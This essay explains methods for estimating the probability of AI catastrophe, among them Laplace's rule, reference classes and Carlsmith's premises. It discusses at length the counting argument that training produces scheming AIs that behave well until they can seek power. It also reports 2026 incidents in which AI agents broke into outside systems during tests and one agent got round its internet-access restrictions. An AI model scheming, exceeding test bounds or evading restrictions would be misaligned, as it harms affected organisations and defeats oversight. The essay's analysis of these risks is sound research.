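Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. We can derive the formula by marking a random point on a line one metre long and letting p be its distance in metres from the left end. For each trial, we drop a dart at random on the line and count a success if it lands left of the mark, which has probability p. After n trials, the mark and the darts make n + 1 points, which divide the line into n + 2 gaps. Since all the points fell at random,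 the next dart is equally likely to land in any of the gaps. If s darts lie left of the mark, so do s + 1 of the gaps, so the next trial succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2).

An event that has never happened has s = 0, so its probability on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). The same picture covers longer periods. If no trial has succeeded, the mark is the leftmost of n + 1 points. It will still be the leftmost after m more darts if it is the leftmost of all n + m + 1 points. Every point is equally likely to be the leftmost, so the probability of m further trials without a success is:

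[1 / (n + m + 1)] / [1 / (n + 1)] = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. If we treat each year since then as a trial, there have been 70 without a catastrophe, and the probability of one in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The probability of getting through the 74 years to 2100 without one is 71/145, so the probability of a catastrophe by then is about 51%. If we count from 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there have been only four trials. The probability for the next year is then 1/6, or about 17%, and the probability by 2100 is about 94%.

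Neither start date is satisfactory. Counting from 1956 assumes that a year of work on 1950s draughts-playing programs was as dangerous as a year with today's systems. Starting in 2022 mostly avoids this problem, but four years is such a short record that the estimate depends almost entirely on Laplace's assumption about p.

The length of a trial matters much less here. Counting from 1956 in months rather than years gives 840 trials so far and 888 to come, and the probability by 2100 is still 51%. The kind of event we count matters more. If each release of a powerful new model is a trial, and companies release more of them every year, then most of the trials between 1956 and 2100 are still to come and the probability rises.

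The rule also gives contradictory answers when someone applies it to several events at once. For example, AI could wipe out humanity on any of the seven days of the week, and if each day counts as a separate event, none of the seven has happened in the past 70 years. By the calculation above, each has a 51% probability by 2100. Only one of them can happen, yet their probabilities add up to more than 350%. A version of the rule handles more than two outcomes, but the forecaster has to decide how many outcomes there are.

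Laplace added that someone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the rule implies.

### Starting from a lower chance

Laplace's rule is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, adds half of each. It gives (s + ½)/(n + 1). For an event that has never happened, this is about half of Laplace's figure.

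With both priors, the first trial has a 50% chance of success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that this is far too high for an ambitious research project. He wanted a prior for when someone will build AGI, and asked what a person should have believed in 2021 if they had been isolated since 1956 and told only, once a year, about the inputs to AI research and that nobody had built AGI yet. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of success within a year and 91% within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones.

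Davidson therefore lets the user choose the first-trial probability, 1/N, and the number of imaginary successes, v. After n failures, the probability of success on the next trial is:

1 / (N + n/v)

When N = 2, v = 1 gives Laplace's rule and v = ½ gives the Jeffreys prior. The table applies the formula to an AI catastrophe, with v = 1 in the last three rows.

| Prior | Next year, counting from 1956 | By 2100, counting from 1956 | Next year, counting from 2022 | By 2100, counting from 2022 |
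|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.4% | 51% | 17% | 94% |
| Jeffreys | 0.7% | 30% | 10% | 77% |
| First-trial probability 1 in 100 | 0.6% | 30% | 1% | 42% |
| First-trial probability 1 in 300 | 0.3% | 17% | 0.3% | 20% |
| First-trial probability 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 0.7% |

The start date matters a lot in the top rows and hardly at all in the bottom ones. Someone who begins at 1 in 300 has dropped only to 1 in 370 after 70 years without the event. Davidson similarly argues that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is far away, and that anyone who gives it a very low probability by 2036 must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. If a forecaster uses this method and gets 0.7% for a catastrophe by 2100, that figure likewise comes from the first-trial probability.

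To choose a first-trial probability for AGI, Davidson looked at several kinds of past development, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 examples of these, with a median completion time of 75 years. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 per year, with 1 in 300 as his central value, but he calls all the supporting arguments "fairly weak" and thinks reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4% if a trial is a calendar year, 8% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. The last two are higher because he expected research work and computing power to keep growing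 fast. He averages over such models, gives 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. With other inputs that he finds plausible, the figure for 2100 ranges from 5% to 35%.

These numbers do not apply to catastrophe. Scientific fields often achieve their goals, which is a reason to expect AGI, but AI companies are not trying to cause a catastrophe. A forecaster could still use Davidson's 20% as the chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and combine it with a separate estimate of the risk of catastrophe if it does. But Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, and much more of that evidence exists in 2026 than when he wrote.

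A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, objects that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and calls the approach "useless". Davidson had anticipated part of this. He argues that the model is just a convenient way of spreading probability over the total effort that AGI might take, so the trials needn't be real. He also compared it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and the two agreed to within a factor of two after a few decades. This is a fair defence of the method for AGI, but it is less convincing for catastrophe, where the danger depends on what AI systems can do rather than how much effort people have spent.

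### Borrowing a rate from similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as similar enough to supply a base rate. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed dangerous technologies, natural threats to humanity, and species that lost out to other species.

Humans dominate other animals mainly through intelligence, and AI may become more intelligent than humans, which is the basis for the comparison with species. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, thousands of years after modern humans reached Europe. At least three other kinds of human died out within the last 100,000 years or so, leaving only ours. If we treat these as four trials in which the less capable species always lost, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that the less capable species will lose the next one. If we instead count all mammal species that have shared the planet with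 modern humans, more than 6,000 have survived and a few hundred have gone extinct, so the rate falls to a few percent.

Neither version includes the fact that people design AI systems, test them and decide whether to run them, which Neanderthals could not do with their rivals. AI systems also don't need our food or territory as a competing species does. But the comparison may understate the danger, because AI can improve much faster than any species evolves. Researchers still argue about how far modern humans were responsible for the Neanderthals' disappearance.

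Past technologies are a more reassuring reference class, but they provide weak evidence about AI because most of them, such as the zip, could never have killed everyone. People have invented thousands of technologies, and none has caused human extinction. If we count a thousand of them, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. A narrower class, limited to technologies that might have caused extinction, contains nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and perhaps a few others. This class resembles AI more closely, but it is too small and too recent to give a precise rate. It also lacks the feature of AI that worries people most, the ability to make plans.

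The record of natural risks is much longer. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be:

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006

At a rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the probability of surviving for 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so they treat that rate as an almost certain upper bound. At 1 in 87,000 per year, the probability would be about 10%, and they think the true rate is likely to be lower than that. Over the 74 years to 2100, a rate of 1 in 87,000 adds up to a risk of less than 0.1%.

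This rate is the best supported of the three but the least relevant to AI. It covers asteroids, volcanoes and other threats that were present throughout those 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it offers no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors didn't face. Given this rate, someone who puts extinction by 2100 at 5% must attribute nearly all of that risk to something new.

Davidson advises AGI forecasters to use several reference classes, derive a rough constraint from each, and weight them by relevance. This keeps a forecaster from picking only the class that gives the answer they already had. But the weights still depend on judgement, and because the rates range from 0.1% to 83%, the weights largely determine the result.

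### Counting the goals an AI might have

Another way to get a prior is to list the possibilities and give each the same probability. This is the principle of indifference, and it works well for a lost key that could be in any of ten identical drawers. The counting argument applies this principle to AI. An advanced AI could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and only a few of them are compatible with human survival. Unless its training favours those few, the argument goes, we should expect it to have one of the others.

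Joe Carlsmith uses a narrower version in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether AI systems will behave well in training so that they can gain power later. He calls such systems schemers, and thinks that a large part of the case for expecting them rests on some form of counting. In the "strict" form, a system without hidden aims needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since scoring well is only a means to it. There are therefore more possible schemers, so training will probably produce one. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" form more persuasive, though he admits that it is "not especially principled". In this form, there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

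Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) gives another version, using Buck Shlegeris's analogy, in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal follows it because he expects God to punish him if he doesn't. Models of all three kinds behave identically in training. Hubinger argues that there is essentially one way to be a Jesus and several ways to be a Luther, but a huge number of ways to be a Pascal, because Pascal can care about anything in the long run.

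Hubinger uses the count as a rough measure of simplicity. A description of an AI system is shorter if it can leave the system's final goal almost entirely open. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, which halves the probability for each extra bit, a goal that takes 10 bits to specify is about a million times as probable as one that takes 30. Nobody knows the real description lengths. Hubinger also notes that a schemer has to do extra computation to work out what its trainers want, which makes schemers less probable if training favours fast systems.

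Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A neural network can match its training examples and still do almost anything on new ones, so far more networks fail on new examples than succeed. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce a network that fails. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 examples would get only about one in 20,000 of the other sums right. Yet trained networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to score almost perfectly on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones, which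 shows that such networks are possible even though ordinary training avoids them.

Belrose and Pope trace the counting argument's error to the principle of indifference. They point out that dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way, and that dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give 50% for any event. Some philosophers would restrict the principle to the fundamental causes of things. The counting argument could still work under that restriction if an AI system had a separate component that stored its goal and drove its behaviour. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a component, and regard a goal as a summary of how a system behaves. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

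The parody works against anyone who treats all the functions that fit the training data as equally likely. Hubinger replied that he had never done so, because he was counting the programs that produce a behaviour and not the behaviours themselves. Suppose a program has 100 bits, and a general rule for addition needs 20 of them while a table of memorised answers needs 60. The other bits can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule and 2⁴⁰ contain the table. About a trillion times as many programs contain the rule, so this kind of counting correctly predicts that networks will generalise. A critic answered that nobody knows how to do this count for a real neural network. That is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but it doesn't make the parody work against Hubinger's argument.

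Carlsmith replied with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should give a high probability to a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he recently chose golf, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shows that counting failed once, but it tells us little about where he ate. Carlsmith added that evidence about Bob's tastes could quickly outweigh the count, and that he would welcome the same kind of evidence about training. Belrose and Pope offer a little of it. For example, they say that networks tend to change their output only gradually as the input changes, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly. They need such evidence to support their figure of 0.1%, because even if the counting argument is worthless, that only removes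 a reason for a high probability of scheming and doesn't justify a very low one.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) revives the doubt about indifference with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until we specify how to choose it, and the same is true of a "random" goal.

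A commenter answered that however we describe the space of goals, those that favour humans will occupy a tiny part of it unless we build them in. The post's author replied that of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet evolution produces legged animals all the time because legs are useful. Nobody yet knows whether training selects for harmless goals as reliably. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still accepts that counting provides some evidence.

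The count gives the prior odds, and training gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose that before training, harmful goals are a million times as probable as harmless ones. If training favours harmless goals by a factor of 10,000, the probability of a harmless goal is 1%. If it favours them by a factor of 100 million, the probability is 99%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how training works, and experiments with simple systems can settle only part of it. In one experiment, a program learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin was always there. After its trainers moved the coin in just a few percent of the games, it learned to go for the coin itself. That is encouraging, but a program that simple couldn't have schemed. A capable schemer would also have gone for the coin, so we can't tell from this result whether a capable system is scheming.

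### How far evidence moves people

People who start from different priors can update correctly on the same evidence and still disagree, like the couple with the smoke alarm. Suppose a piece of evidence favours a coming AI catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Prior | After one such piece | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |

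If two people start at 1% and 10% and agree that each new piece of evidence triples the odds of catastrophe, the gap between their probabilities grows from 9 percentage points to 22 after one piece and 42 after two. The ratio of their odds stays at 11 to 1. Their probabilities converge only when enough evidence brings both close to 0 or 100%. Both may have updated correctly and still disagree after a year of news, so their disagreement isn't proof that either is ignoring the facts.

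The table assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Five newspaper articles about one incident amount to roughly one piece of evidence, and someone who multiplies the odds by 3 for each article will wrongly go from 1% to 71%. A likelihood ratio also requires two probabilities: that of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and that of the same evidence if it is false. Even a frightening event has a ratio of 1 if it was equally likely in both cases, and it should not change the estimate.

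A forecaster's current probability must also equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If one result would raise their estimate, the absence of that result has to lower it.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation during the companies' security tests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Both companies then paused some of their training or testing. Whether these incidents should raise or lower someone's estimate of the risk depends on what they would have expected to see if the risk were high and if it were low.

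One reader sees agents doing things that their developers didn't ask for and didn't notice in time. She thinks there was a 60% chance of incidents like these by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises her probability of catastrophe from 10% to 18%.

Another reader sees a warning that came early enough to be useful. He thinks a catastrophe is most likely if dangerous behaviour stays hidden until AI systems are too powerful to stop, and least likely if companies have a public scare while they can still respond. He reverses her two probabilities, so his likelihood ratio is ½ and his estimate falls from 10% to about 5%.

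Both updates are coherent, but each person has to accept that a summer without incidents would have moved their estimate the other way. On her numbers, a quiet summer would have lowered her estimate from 10% to 6%. If she would have taken it as a sign that the companies were hiding something, she can't also treat the incidents as bad news to the same degree. On his numbers, a quiet summer would have raised his estimate to 16%. Many people who find the incidents reassuring probably wouldn't have been alarmed by a quiet summer, in which case they haven't updated consistently.

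The two readers may also disagree because she is mostly judging the break-ins and he is mostly judging the response. The likelihood ratio for the combined evidence is the ratio for the break-ins multiplied by the ratio for the response, given that the break-ins happened. If the first is 2 and the second is ½, they cancel out and the estimate doesn't change. Splitting the evidence this way makes the disagreement easier to investigate, because later events can show whether the response is working. In September, OpenAI reported that another agent had got round the restrictions on its internet access during training. That counts somewhat against the view that the summer's warning had solved the problem, although OpenAI reacted by pausing more of its work.

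A third reader might have been sure that something like this would happen whether or not AI is dangerous in the long run, since companies were giving capable agents hacking tasks and making mistakes in setting up the tests. His likelihood ratio is close to 1. He would learn more from details, such as whether the agents understood that they had left the test, than from the break-in itself.

### What humanity's survival shows

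Humanity's survival so far is the longest run of reassuring evidence. Some philosophers think it is weaker evidence than it looks, because if humanity had died out in 1962, no one would now be estimating the risk. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that the way we get our evidence limits what we can observe. Similarly, a fisherman whose net lets small fish through shouldn't conclude from his catch that the lake has no small fish.

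Suppose the annual risk of human extinction from any cause since 1945 has been either 1% or 0.01%. The probability of surviving 81 years is 44% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. By ordinary updating, survival favours the lower risk by a factor of 2.2, so if we began at 50% for each, the lower risk is now at 69%. But if we include only histories in which somebody is alive to ask, the probability of finding that humanity survived is 100% at either risk. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so 81 years of survival is not evidence for either risk level. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the past catastrophes that this effect would hide from us.

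The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests a flaw in this reasoning. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. Although he couldn't have observed being shot dead, his survival still needs an explanation, and it is strong evidence that they meant to miss. Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, also argues that the historical record is not biased in the way Ćirković and colleagues suppose.

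A similar argument applies to the example above. A woman alive in 1945 could have written down the two hypotheses and waited. In 2026 she would be entitled to favour the lower risk by a factor of 2.2, like the prisoner. Her grandson, born in 1990, knows everything she knows about the world, so it would be odd if he had to ignore evidence she can use. A defender of the selection effect can answer that he, unlike her, would never have existed if humanity had died out in 1962. Whether that matters depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled.

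The effect also applies in full only to events that leave no observers. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to record it, so the fact that AI has never caused one is ordinary evidence. Near misses, smaller disasters and the extinction rates of other species are ordinary evidence too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used those extinction rates to check their bound.

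For AI, the dispute makes little practical difference. Hardly anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction this century thought it likely to happen before 2026, because earlier systems couldn't have done it. Someone who puts the risk by 2100 at 50% and someone who puts it at 0.1% would both have put humanity's chance of surviving until now at nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 even if there is no selection effect.

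## Breaking the risk into steps

Instead of choosing a single prior for catastrophe, forecasters can list the events that would have to happen on the way to it and judge them one at a time. They estimate the first event, then the second supposing that the first has happened, then the third supposing that both have, and multiply the results:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

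This holds for any three events, whether or not they influence each other. The multiplication is therefore valid, and any error must come from the numbers or the choice of steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He estimated the probability that by 2070 humanity permanently loses power to AI systems it can no longer control. He focuses on what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

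| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
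| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 14% that Hadshar reports comes from the fourth row. Most of the optimism in the final figure comes from premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need systems that behave well in the circumstances they actually encounter, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many of those that don't, unless they deceived their testers. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is equivalent to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the defeat of humanity.

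In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He didn't break the new figure down by premise. Even certainty about premise 1 would have raised the product only to 7.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about something besides the pace of AI progress. Modest changes could have been enough, since raising the probabilities of the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would have doubled the product to 10.4%.

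He had warned readers not to rely on the number. The product was about 1% with the lowest inputs he found reasonable and about 40% with the highest. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues he knew largely because they too worried about AI.

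Even if all six numbers are right, their product is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive, or systems that lack one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He also left out catastrophes in which the wrong people gain too much power through AI, so his figure doesn't cover all existential risk from AI.

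### The multiple-stage objection

Critics of long chains like this one argue that dividing an event into many stages tends to make it look less probable than it is. They call this the "multiple stage fallacy", a term Carlsmith takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI catastrophe.

Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can produce too low an estimate if people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Suppose someone's evidence supports 90% for each of six premises, but they write 80% because 90% feels overconfident. The product is then 26% instead of 53%, and each further premise underestimated in this way would make it too low by a larger factor.

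It can also happen because people fail to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose half the students on a course are strong and pass each exam with probability 90%, and the other half are weak and pass each with probability 10%. A student picked at random has a 50% chance of passing any one exam. A teacher who uses 50% for all six exams and multiplies gets a 1.6% chance that the student passes them all, but the right answer is 27%. Someone who has passed the first exam is probably a strong student, so their chance of passing the second is 82%, and after that it is close to 90% each time.

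Carlsmith's premises could mislead in the same way. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, despite everyone's incentives to prevent it, then governments are probably less competent or the systems more dangerous than people now expect. The probability for premise 5 has to reflect that. Carlsmith tried to account for this, writing that premise 4 becomes much more probable once he supposes premises 2 and 3, and that things look "dire" by premise 5. Whether his 40% for premise 5 is high enough is a matter of judgement.

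He replies to the objection that people who use fewer stages, or none, can make the opposite mistake. A forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many separate things it requires, and some events do require many. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, so both versions round to 5%. The short version should give the higher figure, since it doesn't require strong incentives and so covers more cases, but the two results differ by much less than his uncertainty. The check is also weak because, as he admits, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

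The same bias can raise the estimate of catastrophe if the forecaster breaks survival into steps instead. Suppose someone argues that humanity will survive only if six things go right, and gives each of them 80%. That makes survival 26% likely and catastrophe 74%. A reluctance to go above 80% for any step now lowers the estimate of survival. Before trusting either kind of product, a reader should check whether every step is necessary.

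### When the probabilities are themselves uncertain

Carlsmith gave each premise a single probability and multiplied them, though he was unsure of every number. Statisticians call this kind of doubt parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure they assume is right. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay, argues that people who neglect it overestimate the danger. The essay was an entry in a competition held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 15% and sought arguments that could change that estimate.

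The author surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The author based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but set no deadline, added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately told an AI to cause, and asked respondents to suppose that someone had built AGI. The average answers to the six questions ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%.

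The survey also asked for the probability of the conclusion directly, which provided a small test of the multiple-stage objection. The average direct answer was 23.2%. Among the self-described experts it was 39.1%, compared with 29.6% from multiplying their probabilities for each step. Multiplying the steps gave lower figures, as the objection predicts, but only by about a fifth to a quarter.

The author then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why humans have found no alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer separately picked a respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About 38% of the results fell in the lowest band of risk and roughly another 13% were above that band but below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all 5,000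 was about 1.6%. The author concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Low results dominate because one low answer sharply reduces the product, and multiplying by a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. The author found the same pattern when using the probabilities from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report instead of the survey answers. When the author instead varied Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to 5%, so the pattern came from the wide disagreement among Carlsmith and the reviewers.

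### The mean and the typical value

Whether the 1.6% is a good estimate of the risk depends on what kind of average a forecaster should use. Suppose a thief can steal a painting only by getting past a guard and then opening a lock. The owner thinks the thief's chance of getting past the guard is equally likely to be 2% or 50%. She thinks his chance of opening the lock is also equally likely to be 2% or 50%, independently of the guard.

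| | Good lock (2%) | Bad lock (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Good guard (2%) | 0.04% | 1% |
| Bad guard (50%) | 1% | 25% |

The four cases are equally likely. In three of them the risk is 1% or less, and both the median and the geometric mean are about 1%. The arithmetic mean is (0.04% + 1% + 1% + 25%) / 4, or about 6.8%, nearly seven times as high.

If the painting is worth $1 million and the owner is deciding whether to insure it, she should use the 6.8% figure. An insurer with 400 such customers, 100 of each kind, should expect about 27 thefts. If it charged each customer $10,000, on the grounds that the typical risk is 1%, it would collect $4 million and pay out $27 million. The same probability applies to the owner, even though she has only one painting. To calculate it, she multiplies her credence in each of the four cases by the chance of a theft in that case and adds the results, which gives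 the arithmetic mean. The worst case contributes 6.25 of the 6.8 percentage points, so an average that gives it little weight would lead her to buy far too little insurance.

The same reasoning applies to catastrophe, which also happens once or not at all. In the simulation, the 5% of results at 50% or higher add at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean, so the overall probability can't be 1.6% if we read the results as the author does, as possible worlds with different levels of risk. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 results was about 9.7%.

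That mean can be calculated without a simulation. When the simulation draws each factor independently, the mean of the products tends to the product of the means, and multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers also gives about 9.7%. The 18.7% was higher because the author combined the answers to each question using the geometric mean of their odds, which gives extra weight to answers close to 0 or 100%. Averaging the 5,000 products the same way gave 1.6%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore reflects the averages the author chose at each stage. There are respectable arguments for using the geometric mean of odds to pool several people's answers to one question, but the owner of the painting isn't pooling opinions.

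The author put less weight on the 1.6% than on the spread of the results, arguing that the spread is useful for planning. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to stay safe, while in a low-risk world they could treat the risk more like that of a natural pandemic. It would therefore be worth paying to find out which world we are in. The same is true for the museum. If the owner has someone inspect the lock, her 6.8% will change to either 0.5% or 13%, and she can then decide about the insurance.

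But the owner's table describes real differences between locks and guards, whereas the survey recorded differences between people. Suppose two respondents both answer 50% when asked whether humans would fail to contain a dangerous AI. One thinks the outcome would depend on chance. The other thinks containment is either nearly certain to work or nearly certain to fail, but can't tell which. Only the second thinks we could be in either a low-risk world or a high-risk one, yet the survey records the same answer for both respondents. The spread of answers therefore can't establish the probability that we live in a low-risk world.

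Another objection is that the method treats answers as independent. It combines one person's answer to one question with another person's answer to the next, so it loses each person's overall outlook. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of two steps and a pessimist gives 90% for each. Their own estimates are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random gives 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, which average 25%. In the survey, ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, and five of those ten gave more than one, which suggests that low answers tended to come from the same people. The author acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". A few people also had a large effect on the headline estimate. After the author removed the most extreme answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

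### Risk models for particular harms

Carlsmith's premises cover decades of history, and there are no records of how often such things happen. Regulators and AI companies often need to answer narrower questions, such as how much a new model will add to the damage from cyber attacks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model such risks with "state of the art" methods, but it doesn't define those methods.

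One candidate comes from the organisation SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first choose scenarios, each of which combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a method of attack. They divide each scenario into four factors: how many groups carry out such attacks, how often each group tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed at every step, and how much damage a success does. They estimate a baseline for each factor, for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate the uplift, meaning how much AI changes it.

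| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $48 million |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than doubles because the increases multiply. A test of the AI model's hacking skill alone would not reveal this, because it does not measure how many attackers there are or how often they try. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to estimate each factor for a given score on such a test, so that they can update the overall estimate when a new model scores higher.

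The experts give a most likely value for each factor and a range around it. For probabilities, the SaferAI method turns these answers into Beta distributions, a family of curves that spread credence over the values from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its density at p is proportional to:

p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

Suppose an expert thinks an attacker most likely has a 20% chance of getting through some step, and is 90% sure the true figure lies between 8% and 47%. A beta distribution with a = 3 and b = 9 fits this answer well. Its mean is a/(a + b), or 25%, which is higher than the most likely value because the range extends further above 20% than below it. Someone who put 20% into the model and ignored the range would underestimate the expected damage.

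The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the damage, and repeats this many times. The output is a distribution of annual damage, which lets Murray and colleagues make claims such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion". *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses much the same technique, but here the mean and the spread have separate uses. An insurer can set premiums by the mean, and a government worried about one ruinous year can look at the upper end of the range.

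SaferAI tested the method on cyber attacks, where police and security companies have at least some data for a baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The researchers divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and measured AI models' skill with two sets of hacking problems, Cybench and BountyBench. Their estimates came from human experts and from language models acting as experts. They found uplift across the types of attack. In some scenarios AI made attackers more capable, while in others it let them attack more often or allowed less skilled people to take part.

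### Correlated steps

A simulation can draw each factor separately only if the factors are independent, and in cyber attacks they often aren't. Suppose an attack requires an AI model to write malicious software and then hide it from the victim's defences. There is a 30% chance that the model is good at hacking, in which case it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task. Otherwise, it has a 10% chance at each. Overall, its chance of success at each task is 31%, and multiplying 31% by 31% gives a 9.6% chance of a successful attack. The true figure is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.1², or about 20%, because a model that can write the software can probably hide it too.

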